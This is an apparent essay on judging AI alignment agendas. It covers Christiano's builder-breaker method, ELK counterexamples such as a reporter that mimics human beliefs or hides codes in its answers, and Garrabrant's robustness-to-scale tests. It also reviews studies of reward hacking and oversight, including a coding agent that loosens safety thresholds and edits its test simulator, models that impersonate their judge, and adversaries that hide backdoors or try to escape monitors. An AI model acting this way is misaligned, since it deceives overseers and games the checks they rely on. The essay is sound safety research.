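Christiano concedes in *Directions and desiderata* (2017) that there may be no secure, competitive and scalable method, but he gives two reasons to look for one anyway. First, it is very hard to know in advance what is possible, and he saw no fundamental obstacle at the time. Second, if there is an obstacle, understanding it in detail would help researchers choose a less ambitious goal, and would give everyone else time to build institutions that can cope with imperfect alignment. The requirements might also be almost achievable, in which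 case researchers would need to weaken them only slightly.

A commenter on the essay doubted that researchers would ever find a demonstrably robust method or prove that none exists, though they might spend years trying. Meanwhile, ordinary AI systems might turn out to be robust enough to avoid catastrophic failure, in which case most of the effort would have been wasted. The commenter was unsure about this, because conceptual work of the kind Christiano recommends has sometimes been very important.

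The objection is a strong argument against making these requirements the goal of all alignment research. It is a much weaker argument against using them to judge an agenda, because an evaluator can see where a particular method falls short without knowing whether a perfect one exists. ARC has a similar working rule and drops its own methods if they scale worse than training does. If an agenda misses the standard, it is worth recording by how much. A constant overhead of 20% calls for some regulation or goodwill among developers, while an overhead that doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute needs an agreement that gets stronger as the temptation to break it grows.

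## Searching for failures with the builder–breaker method

One plausible failure is enough to show that a method misses a strict standard, and thinking of one is often easier than working out how the method would behave in general. Christiano therefore organises his research around looking for such failures. *My research methodology* describes how he alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. ARC later presented this as a game between a "builder", who proposes algorithms, and a "breaker", who looks for ways they could fail. One person can play both roles with pen and paper.

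### The procedure

The builder starts from an unaligned benchmark, which is an ordinary way of training a capable AI, and proposes an aligned alternative that should cost about as much and work about as well. The breaker wins the round by giving a plausible story in which the alternative becomes egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. If the proposal is vague, the breaker tries to show that every algorithm that fits the description would fail. If that is too hard, the builder fills in details, which usually makes a failure easier to find.

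The breaker must then make the story more concrete, because a vague story can hide a contradiction. If the added detail conflicts with what is known about the world or machine learning, the story fails and the algorithm survives the round. If there is no conflict, the builder can repair the algorithm, replace it, or add an explicit assumption that rules the story out. For example, Christiano is willing to assume "strategy-stealing", roughly that people with aligned AI could copy whatever strategies an unaligned AI might use to gain influence. Adding an assumption is legitimate, but the algorithm's promise then depends on it, so an evaluator should add it to the agenda's record.

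The game can end in two ways. The builder may find a precise algorithm that nobody can break, which researchers should then implement and test. Or the failure stories may add up to a general explanation of why no algorithm can work. Christiano counts this as a kind of victory too, because it would reveal the fundamental difficulty and perhaps the assumptions that any successful approach would need. A commenter on his post compared the game to the advice of Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist known for impossibility proofs. She and her colleagues often alternated between trying to solve a problem and trying to prove it unsolvable, switching whenever they got stuck.

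Christiano expects this approach to be faster than experiments, since a researcher can reject an algorithm after studying one extreme toy case. It also doesn't require forecasting what future AI will look like. The drawback is that an algorithm must meet a much higher standard, which he accepts may be impossible.

### Human feedback and the meaning of "plausible"

Christiano's first example is the algorithm that trains on human ratings of predicted videos. In his failure story, the prediction network models the world better than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways that the network readily predicts but people cannot see. An AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras. The false footage can look better than any future that could really happen, so a search for the most highly rated plan would select one that involves tampering.

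Christiano checks the story by adding detail. Perhaps the AI's job is to design a new computing cluster, and it can corrupt the benchmarks that people use to measure the cluster's performance. It might open a security hole nobody understands by changing some configuration files, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Nothing he knows about the world rules out these events, so he rejects the algorithm and looks for a better one.

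He doesn't need to show that the failure is likely. As he puts it in the comments, a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible". Hubinger observes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people can still check current models by reading what they did. That is evidence about when the failure might arrive, but it doesn't refute the story, which is about models whose work raters can no longer check.

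The bar for the breaker is low, but a useful failure story still has to include what the model learned, why that earned a good score in training, and why it later causes harm. Anyone can claim that any algorithm's training will miss some situation and that the AI will do something terrible there. This is hard to refute, but it gives the builder nothing to fix. Careful people may still disagree about whether a story has enough detail, which also makes it harder to classify whole agendas by whether they survive.

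### Iterated amplification and when to abandon an algorithm

An obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. Iterated amplification and debate both do this, and Christiano looks for a story in which every method of this kind would fail.

Suppose an AI learns how the physical world works by watching a huge number of videos. It learns by gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network little by little to reduce its errors. The resulting model predicts what cameras will show and what happens off screen, such as what code a computer is running. These predictions are valuable and have no close substitute. But the search that found the model was far more complex than anything the AI can do while answering a question, and it produced too many intermediate results to store in the network. Nobody can divide the search among assistants,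 so they never get access to what the model represents about off-screen events.

If people refuse to rely on the model, they fall behind competitors who use it. If they rely on it, the AI may find a plan in which computers outside anyone's view take over the cameras, and the assistants cannot warn people. Either choice defeats the algorithm, but the breaker needs both requirements to show this, because without the demand for competitiveness the builder could give up the model. Christiano calls this kind of knowledge, which an AI uses but people cannot get it to report, "inaccessible information". Debate has a separate problem with obfuscated arguments, which are false but too large for anyone to find the flaw.

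Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the method but asked how Christiano knows when a story is strong enough to justify going back to designing algorithms. Critics had pointed out years earlier that amplification might fail to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Shah thought inaccessible information seemed like a clearer and more general version of that objection, so he found it odd that the objection had not made Christiano return to algorithm design sooner.

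Christiano answered that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how amplification could fail, but until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental new ingredients. He had moved to applied work in 2016, which slowed his thinking about the theory. He saw no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

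The rules therefore don't settle whether to repair an idea or drop it, and a researcher can reasonably keep working for years on one that has already failed the test. An evaluator has the easier task of recording whether the current version has an unanswered failure story. Any hope of a future repair belongs in a separate entry.

### Imitative generalisation and a story that fell apart

Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposed a way to reach the knowledge that amplification misses, an idea now called imitative generalisation. Developers would search directly for a model of the world that people can understand and use. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it using the example of dog photographs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

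In her example, every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A network might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. It might equally well learn that a husky is any picture with many white pixels in the bottom half, since both rules fit the labelled photographs. Imitative generalisation searches for written instructions, *z*, that maximise

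log P(*z*) + log P(labels | photographs, *z*).

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions before they look at the data. The second measures how well people would predict the labels by following them. Both rules do equally well on the second term, but people find the rule about the fluffy dog much more plausible, so it scores higher overall. People then apply it to the new photographs. Scoring every candidate by hand would take too long, so networks learn to imitate people's judgements.

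For a powerful AI, *z* would have to contain everything a network could learn about the world, in a form that lets people predict what a camera will show and tell whether someone has hacked the camera. Barnes doubts that plain text could do this efficiently, even for vision, and suggests a network with written notes on what its parts do. She considers the whole idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

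Christiano's failure story assumes that these practical problems have been solved. He imagines that the best model of the world describes only atoms, and simulates them in such detail that the video data can be read straight from the memory of the simulated computer. Any *z* that lets people predict the video must contain all these low-level facts. Adding a passage to explain which arrangements of atoms count as a person or a camera would make *z* less probable without improving its predictions. If the passage halved *z*'s probability, the first term would fall by one bit and the second would not change, so the search would leave the passage out. People would then have an excellent model of physics but could not use it to answer the questions they care about.

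This story turned out to be impossible because the computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail along with everything else. Christiano felt "a temporary sigh of relief", but the problem came back in a more realistic form. An AI has to reason about much of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be more fine-grained than human ones, or alien. A passage translating them into human terms would again lower the first term without raising the second. Christiano concluded that this version could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

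The contradiction ruled out the part of the story about atoms, but the same failure could still happen without it, because it requires only that the AI's concepts differ from people's. When a builder defeats a story by finding a contradiction, it is worth checking whether the failure depended on the contradictory part.

Christiano agrees with the many people who object that no real neural network would learn anything as tidy as a physics simulation. But he expects powerful models to include steps that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling, among much else. He has also seen no alignment scheme that works *because* a model is messy, so he doubts that a scheme which fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning. He does accept that a story is implausible if the model in it would be too weak to be dangerous.

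His reply is convincing against an agenda that is claimed to work whatever a network learns. Supporters of a more modest agenda could reject the story by assuming that advanced networks will keep using roughly human concepts. That assumption is empirical, so researchers could look for evidence about it in current networks.

### The diamond in the vault

In ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) address the gap between an AI's concepts and people's. They ask how to train an AI to report what it knows about events that no camera shows. In their example of this problem, usually shortened to ELK, an AI operates the many mechanisms of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses a series whose predicted video looks good to people. But a robber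 might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the lens, and the video would still look good.

To predict such a video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the theft. Developers could therefore add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They could train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly when people cannot tell.

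The breaker replies with a simplified test case in which both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, such as the diamond's location or the voltage on a wire, with arrows showing which ones depend on which. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
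- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the training cases people always know what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Only the direct translator reports a theft that people cannot detect. If the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies those mistakes.

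Christiano and colleagues count something as a counterexample only if the AI understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. This rule avoids arguments about what knowledge really is, but it requires questions with clear answers. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work, one reader doubted that even "the same diamond" has a meaning independent of how people think about diamonds. Those who replied conceded that ARC had no precise definition of an unambiguous question. It had not needed one so far, because every proposal had failed in cases that nobody would dispute.

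### Three rounds of the game

In one round, the builder changes who labels the data. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will give wrong answers in training, so training will favor the direct translator.

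The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter gets every training case right, but it still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands.

The builder next tries to improve human understanding, with AI assistants that do science and explain the results. ARC generously assumes that the assistants are honest and that methods such as debate can train them safely. The breaker replies that gradient descent may learn useful facts with much less computation than any process that also has to explain them. A network that predicts how a protein folds, for example, could take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why. Within a competitive compute budget, people might then never understand as much as the vault's AI, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed humans available would still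 miss some thefts.

Better data alone doesn't seem to be enough, so the builder tries rewarding an internal feature of the honest reporter. One idea is to penalise computation. The human simulator has to work through a person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question, while the direct translator might look up the answer in calculations the predictor has already done.

But translation may require more computation as the predictor grows, while simulating a person does not. Suppose simulating a person takes a billion operations, and translation takes 1,000 operations with a small predictor, rising in proportion to the predictor's size. The penalty strongly favours honesty at first. With a predictor a million times larger, the two reporters require the same amount of computation, and at ten million times larger, the penalty favours the human simulator by a factor of ten. The penalty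 would look successful in experiments on small systems until shortly before it began to select for dishonesty.

Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less conclusive than the earlier ones, because it works only if simulating a person stays easy on all the training questions. They left open the possibility that a clever set of questions could make the simulation take a lot of computation while translation still takes little.

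### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited outsiders to act as builders. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample already on a published list. An entrant could win without solving ELK, as long as the breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat the proposal.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, which was for an especially promising idea that ARC had not considered or one that took a new idea to break. ARC published counterexamples to families of proposals that covered about 90% of the entries, and most entries explored approaches it had already considered.

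The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. A human simulator's answers leave out what really happened, so they should be less helpful. But a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Entrants dealt with this by restricting the possible answers and checking them for consistency. In ARC's next counterexample, the reporter hides the code in its answers about facts that people cannot check and that have little bearing on anything else, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Excluding irrelevant questions would block that simple version. However, whenever tampering is possible, the camera footage does not settle many relevant facts, and a reporter could use those instead.

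Another winning proposal resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest because each later change is small. Developers would train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, starting with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, fundamentally different way of predicting the world. The predictor changes smoothly because the new way has little influence on its predictions at first. But an honest reporter needs a new translator for it, and simulating a person may be simpler than learning one. The final reporter could be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them. An agenda that relies on honesty carrying over from one generation of AI to the next therefore needs a reason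 to expect that no such jump will occur.

These replies required more pessimistic assumptions than the original ones, and in a few cases the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was not sure that the dishonest strategy would be computationally feasible. The contest therefore made the breaker's job harder but did not produce a solution. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues had hoped to be well on the way to a solution by the end of 2022, or at least to understand what makes the problem so difficult. ARC went on to study how to formalise the presumption of independence, which it described as central to its approach to ELK. A later reviewer of the announcement believed that the problem was still open.

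### An unbroken proposal is not a proven one

A proposal survives if the people attacking it cannot think of a plausible failure. As a commenter on Christiano's post noticed, this is weaker than showing that no plausible failure exists. How much weaker depends on who has looked for failures and for how long. ARC had worked on ELK for some time before the contest, and several entries still contained counterexamples that were new to it. A researcher who plays both builder and breaker could easily miss more.

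Christiano would therefore want much more evidence before anyone used a surviving algorithm where failure would be catastrophic. He would look for proofs where possible and test the most important claims one by one. He would also have researchers change the training procedure in the most harmful ways that the argument for safety still allows, then check whether the system remains safe. Experiments might reveal an unforeseen failure or, more likely, a small mismatch between theory and reality. He expects this practical work to be far larger than the theoretical work, even if the theory goes very well.

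A broken proposal may also still work in practice. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that simple training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, and their best attempt at ELK today would include many of their own defeated ideas. The game shows that a method's success depends on some condition, such as a network representing the world in a particular way, but not how likely that condition is to hold. An agenda with an unanswered counterexample could still be a good bet, but its supporters cannot present it as scalable by design unless they assume the counterexample won't occur.

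### Whether the worst case can be solved

In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He also gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution. Many people told him this was far too optimistic, because any algorithm would surely go wrong under some conditions.

Christiano's main argument was that questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear explanation of why there isn't one. He thought worst-case alignment was more like these questions than like a messy practical problem. Modern machine learning also relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and work well at scale, so perhaps alignment could too. He admitted that the analogy with theory is imperfect, because nobody has stated the alignment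 problem precisely. Cryptographers once had the same difficulty, and they started with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had exact definitions. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about both fields, asked why cryptography's record of broken systems did not make Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano thought that theorists had usually been able to describe the attacks in advance, and that the people building the systems had not made security a priority.

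Christiano also had a strong intuition that competent designers should be able to avoid egregious misalignment. His original post called it an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from advanced AI, found this description bizarre, because both men agreed that such misalignment is the default result of optimising hard for almost any goal. A newcomer might conclude from the description that an AI becomes dangerous only if someone adds unusual code. Christiano changed the wording but kept the intuition. If opening a compressed file caused a computer to record every keystroke and send it to a stranger, he would call that strange and extreme, even though software is often that insecure unless programmers take precautions.

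Another commenter observed that most possible bridges would fall down, yet nobody expects a newly finished bridge to collapse. The reply was that this confidence depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stands, which nobody could yet do for AI. That fairly describes the game so far, since the breaker has an answer to nearly every sketch. It weakens the case for Christiano's odds but not the case for playing, because the game is also how anyone would find out that a sketch holds up.

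Most of Christiano's optimism about AI came from thinking that improvised methods might work until early AI systems changed the situation, rather than from expecting this search to succeed. He thought there was around a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, and he wanted researchers to pursue theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

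## Checking what happens when AI capability rises, falls or becomes uneven

A good way to find a failure story is to take a proposal that seems to work and change how capable the AI is. In *Robustness to Scale* (2018), the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant describes three ways to do this. He calls a proposal robust to scale if it keeps working, or at least fails gracefully, when the AI's capability changes. He expects capability to rise a long way, and eventually very fast, so he thinks people will build both scaled-up and partly scaled-up versions of today's systems.

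### The three tests

Robustness to scaling up means that a method does not depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. Like Christiano, Garrabrant asks what would happen if the AI truly maximised its objective. Developers might expect the AI to do a task in a certain way, but a more capable AI might find a disastrous way that nobody had thought of. Or they might add restrictions so that the best way to earn the reward has a side effect they want, but a more capable AI might get around the restrictions.

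Robustness to scaling down means that a method does not depend on the AI being extremely capable. No system works as well with weaker parts, so Garrabrant asks only whether it fails gracefully. His example is an AI that predicts people's judgements and does only what the predicted people would approve of. With perfect predictions, the AI never does anything they would reject, so the scheme is robust to scaling up. It is not robust to scaling down, because errors can multiply as the AI combines many imperfectly predicted judgements, and it may end up pursuing what looks like a random goal. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 predicted judgements, and any one error spoils it. If each judgement is independently right 99.99% of the time, the conclusion is sound 99% of the time. If each is right 99% of the time, that falls to 37%.

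A method is robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on the parts of a system being about equally capable. Suppose one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the planner becomes much more capable than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. The pair might stay safe up to a very high level of capability if both improved together, but could fail much earlier if only the planner improved.

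### Disagreement over which tests matter

A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* cared mainly about scaling up. The commenter saw little reason to worry about scaling down if researchers can show by experiment that a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. Relative scale seemed manageable too, because researchers can often measure two components' capabilities and may have good theoretical reasons to expect the gap to stay small. The commenter's own scheme assumed only that one more step of training does not make a model much better.

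Another reader replied that this assumption may not be enough when the two sides have different jobs, because one more step could improve a model's ability to hide a flaw far more than its ability to find one. The first commenter agreed that these asymmetric games were the interesting case.

A later commenter, adamShimi, also doubted that relative scale was as fundamental as the other two tests, because components trained the same way will not usually differ much in power. He restated the other tests as asking whether a scheme breaks when the AI is perfectly optimal and whether it works only in that case.

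*Robustness to Scaling Down More Important Than I Thought*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture in July 2022, defends the test that had attracted the least interest. The writer had seen scaling down as a criticism of methods that work in the limit, which nobody had at the time, but then noticed that the test also applies to arguments that reduce all of alignment to one smaller problem. Some researchers argue, for example, that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, would be enough, because people who could read everything an AI thinks could catch every problem in time. That argument fails if their tools are very good but miss something important. The writer still thought interpretability research was valuable, but not that it justified dropping everything else.

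This version scales down the alignment method instead of the AI, as the author acknowledged when a reader pointed it out. It is also harder to test. Researchers can measure how often an AI correctly predicts a person's judgement, but to show that their tools reveal everything relevant, they would need to know what those tools had missed.

### Optimising harder against an imperfect reward

Researchers can study scaling up in miniature by optimising an AI harder and harder against a slightly wrong reward. To see when this starts to do harm, they need a true reward for comparison, so they use a large "gold" reward model in place of people and train a smaller proxy to imitate its preferences. When Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised an AI against such a proxy in 2023, the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the distance between the AI's original and new behaviour.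 Beyond a certain distance, it stalled or fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much further developers can safely optimise if they collect more data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers with a fixed model, picked the one the proxy liked best from samples of different sizes, and checked its gold reward. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

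√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* measures how far the AI has moved from its original behaviour. Picking the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a *K* of about 8.

The formula implies that adding data helps very little. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log *M* by only about 40%. To double the *K* that the data can support, developers have to square the number of comparisons, for instance from a thousand to a million. An agenda that relies on collecting more human ratings as AI improves would therefore need an enormous number of them.

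The formula fitted the experimental results well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The gain's slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve. Aouad and colleagues did not extrapolate beyond 300,000 comparisons or 8,192 answers. They also selected among existing answers instead of training an AI against the proxy, and used no human raters, so the result measures over-optimisation at modest pressure and is not a forecast for superhuman AI.

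We have only theory about the limit itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an AI that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Developers could correct either fault after noticing it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

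Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe reward must contain a minimum amount of information about people's preferences. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes needed in case the first choices turn out impossible. For the coding agent, they suggest a minimum of terabytes multiplied by millions or billions.

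The minimum is that large only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and an AI maximising an arbitrary reward would get about 0.01. If a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome with a probability of one in a million, the theorem requires only about 2.3 million bits, less data than a typical photograph contains. The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows for groups of similar outcomes, but the researchers argue this would not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. The theorems describe clearly how a capable AI could turn a flawed reward into a catastrophe, but it is not known whether real preferences meet their conditions.

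### Whether more capable models exploit rewards more

Comparisons of existing models do not show that reward hacking simply rises with capability. *SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents on public tests, which the agents could optimise against, and on held-out tests of the same specification. Nearly all the agents did well on the public tests. Stronger models did better on the held-out tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though never zero. A more capable model is often better at working out what its developers meant.

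In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), model size made little difference. The researchers trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using a weak AI model to check the answers. Among the points the checker newly credited, the share that did not deserve credit rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that comparisons between models can also confuse the effects of size and training. On one test of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests that the amount of optimisation against a reward matters a great deal, so plotting reward hacking against general ability could easily hide the effect Garrabrant's test is about.

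One oversight method has looked better on larger models. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector to flag suspicious answers while labelling training data. According to Canale, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Both figures are for a detector that catches 99% of lies, and the trend held for detectors that catch at least 80%. This result is encouraging for scaling up, but it assumes that the detector stays good enough as the model improves, which depends on the relative scale of the two.

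### When the AI outgrows its overseer

The Elo system, which chess players use to rate one another, turns a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If an overseer has rating *G* and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Suppose the planner and the checker play a symmetric game and both start with an Elo rating of 1,000. Each wins half the time, and this stays true if both rise to 1,400. If only the planner rises to 1,400, the checker's chance of winning falls to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

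Finding a flaw and hiding one are rarely equally difficult, so Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an adversary in four games. They plotted these against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and fitted curves that could be flat at low ability, rise in a straight line, then flatten at high ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the adversary's general rating were 400 points above the first overseer's, allowing a chain of intermediate overseers where that helped.

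| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify the secret killer among them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct answer after two AI debaters argue opposite sides | Judges improve, debaters barely change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots hidden behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
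| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | Monitors improve, adversaries barely change | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the other games' scores, but it is hardly a success, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games.

The slope of each curve matters as much as the gap in general ability. Suppose an overseer and an adversary are equally good at some game, and the adversary then gains 400 general points. The overseer still wins 36% of the time if each general point adds 0.25 points of skill at the game, but only 3% if each adds 1.5 points. An evaluator who knows only the 400-point gap cannot tell which result to expect.

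All four success rates are extrapolations from models with general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, and Engels and colleagues assumed that the lines would continue without flattening. In a simpler counting game, skill did flatten once models had found the best strategy. The same could happen in Backdoor Code, where more capable adversaries wrote more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to detect. That source of improvement may run out once nearly every attempt works. The adversaries had also only been told to deceive, and training could have made them much better at it. The percentages are therefore weak forecasts, but the differences between games are good evidence that oversight does not scale uniformly.

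A stronger AI can be harder to check even when it is not trying to fool anyone. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In mathematics, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from a stronger Qwen model. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. More capable checkers did better overall, but extra capability helped little on the hardest problems.

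### Training against a weaker judge

Training adds pressure to exploit whatever the judge misses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker, fixed Gemini model as the reward. The trained model was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems at first, but soon overtook it. Its reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

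This counts against the view that researchers can settle relative scale by measuring it. A test at the start would have shown two models of similar ability, but the result would soon have been out of date. Kenton and colleagues could see the decline because they knew the correct answers. On tasks where nobody knows them, developers would have seen only the reward rising.

The researchers then used the same model as a critic that argued against each solution, which is a form of debate. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. When they weakened the judge, the model learned to exploit it faster, but letting the solver answer the critic brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge.

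A capable critic can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness, but it can also exploit that weakness. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Nobody has shown that the same limits would work with a much wider gap in ability.

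The best oversight method may depend on the capability gap between the models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreements together instead of debating. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's performance by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a critic helped only if it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could and the judge checked its claims. Some judges checked much less once a critic was added. A good result with one pair of models is therefore weak evidence that the method will work for a pair with a larger capability gap.

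### Using methods that are not robust

Garrabrant did not rule out every method that fails his tests. He admitted that robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve, and that people may have to depend on systems without much of it and "be careful not to push them too far". He asked that anyone who builds such a system at least realise that it is not very robust to scale.

Marklund and colleagues give this advice a mathematical basis with a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, no matter how little information about people's preferences a reward can contain, an AI that optimises some such reward to a limited extent does better than an AI with no information at all. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its original behaviour or by stopping training early. The theorem proves that a useful limit exists but doesn't give a way to find it, and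 limiting optimisation also gives up some of what a more capable AI could do.

Another commenter on Garrabrant's post, drawing on the study of complex systems, warned that properties that seem independent of scale usually hold only over some orders of magnitude. For a non-robust method, developers should therefore record both the highest capability and the largest capability gap between its parts that they have tested. They should also record how they would notice passing either limit. If the method pairs a planner with a checker, they could plant known errors in each new planner's plans and stop using that planner if the checker missed too many. This test would reassure them only if the planted errors were as hard to spot as the planner's own.

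## Finding the empirical assumptions in debate and amplification

An argument that a method will scale usually mixes reasoning that anyone can check with claims about AI or people that could turn out false. To separate the two, an evaluator can write the argument as numbered premises, each specific enough that someone could reject it while accepting the rest. The evaluator can then mark the premises about how models or people behave and ask whether each becomes harder to satisfy as AI becomes more capable.

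Christiano's reward button is a simple case. The argument for it has two empirical premises: the user presses the button only when the AI has done the task well, and training makes the AI do whatever gets the button pressed. A more powerful learning system makes the second premise more likely to hold but the first harder to satisfy, as the party planner example showed.

Amplification and debate are harder to judge. Mathematical results suggest that debate in particular would keep working for far more capable systems, which makes it easy to overlook the empirical assumptions behind those results.

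### How amplification and debate work

Iterated amplification begins with a person and a model that can answer easy questions. Given a harder question, the person splits it into parts, hands each part to a copy of the model and combines the answers. This team is slower than the model alone but can do more. Developers then train a new model to produce the team's answers directly, a step called distillation, and repeat with copies of the new model. If each round let the model handle questions ten times as big, six rounds would let it handle questions a million times as big, and nobody would have to answer a big question whole. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) point out that amplification relies on people to do the splitting, which may not work for tasks beyond human ability.

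Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a judge decides who won. Debate is mainly a way to train AIs, though people can also use it to get advice from them. Developers reward the winner and train both AIs over many debates. In one example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One AI, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person has no passport for Bali, and Bob replies that the person could use an expedited passport service. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. The debate therefore continues until one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

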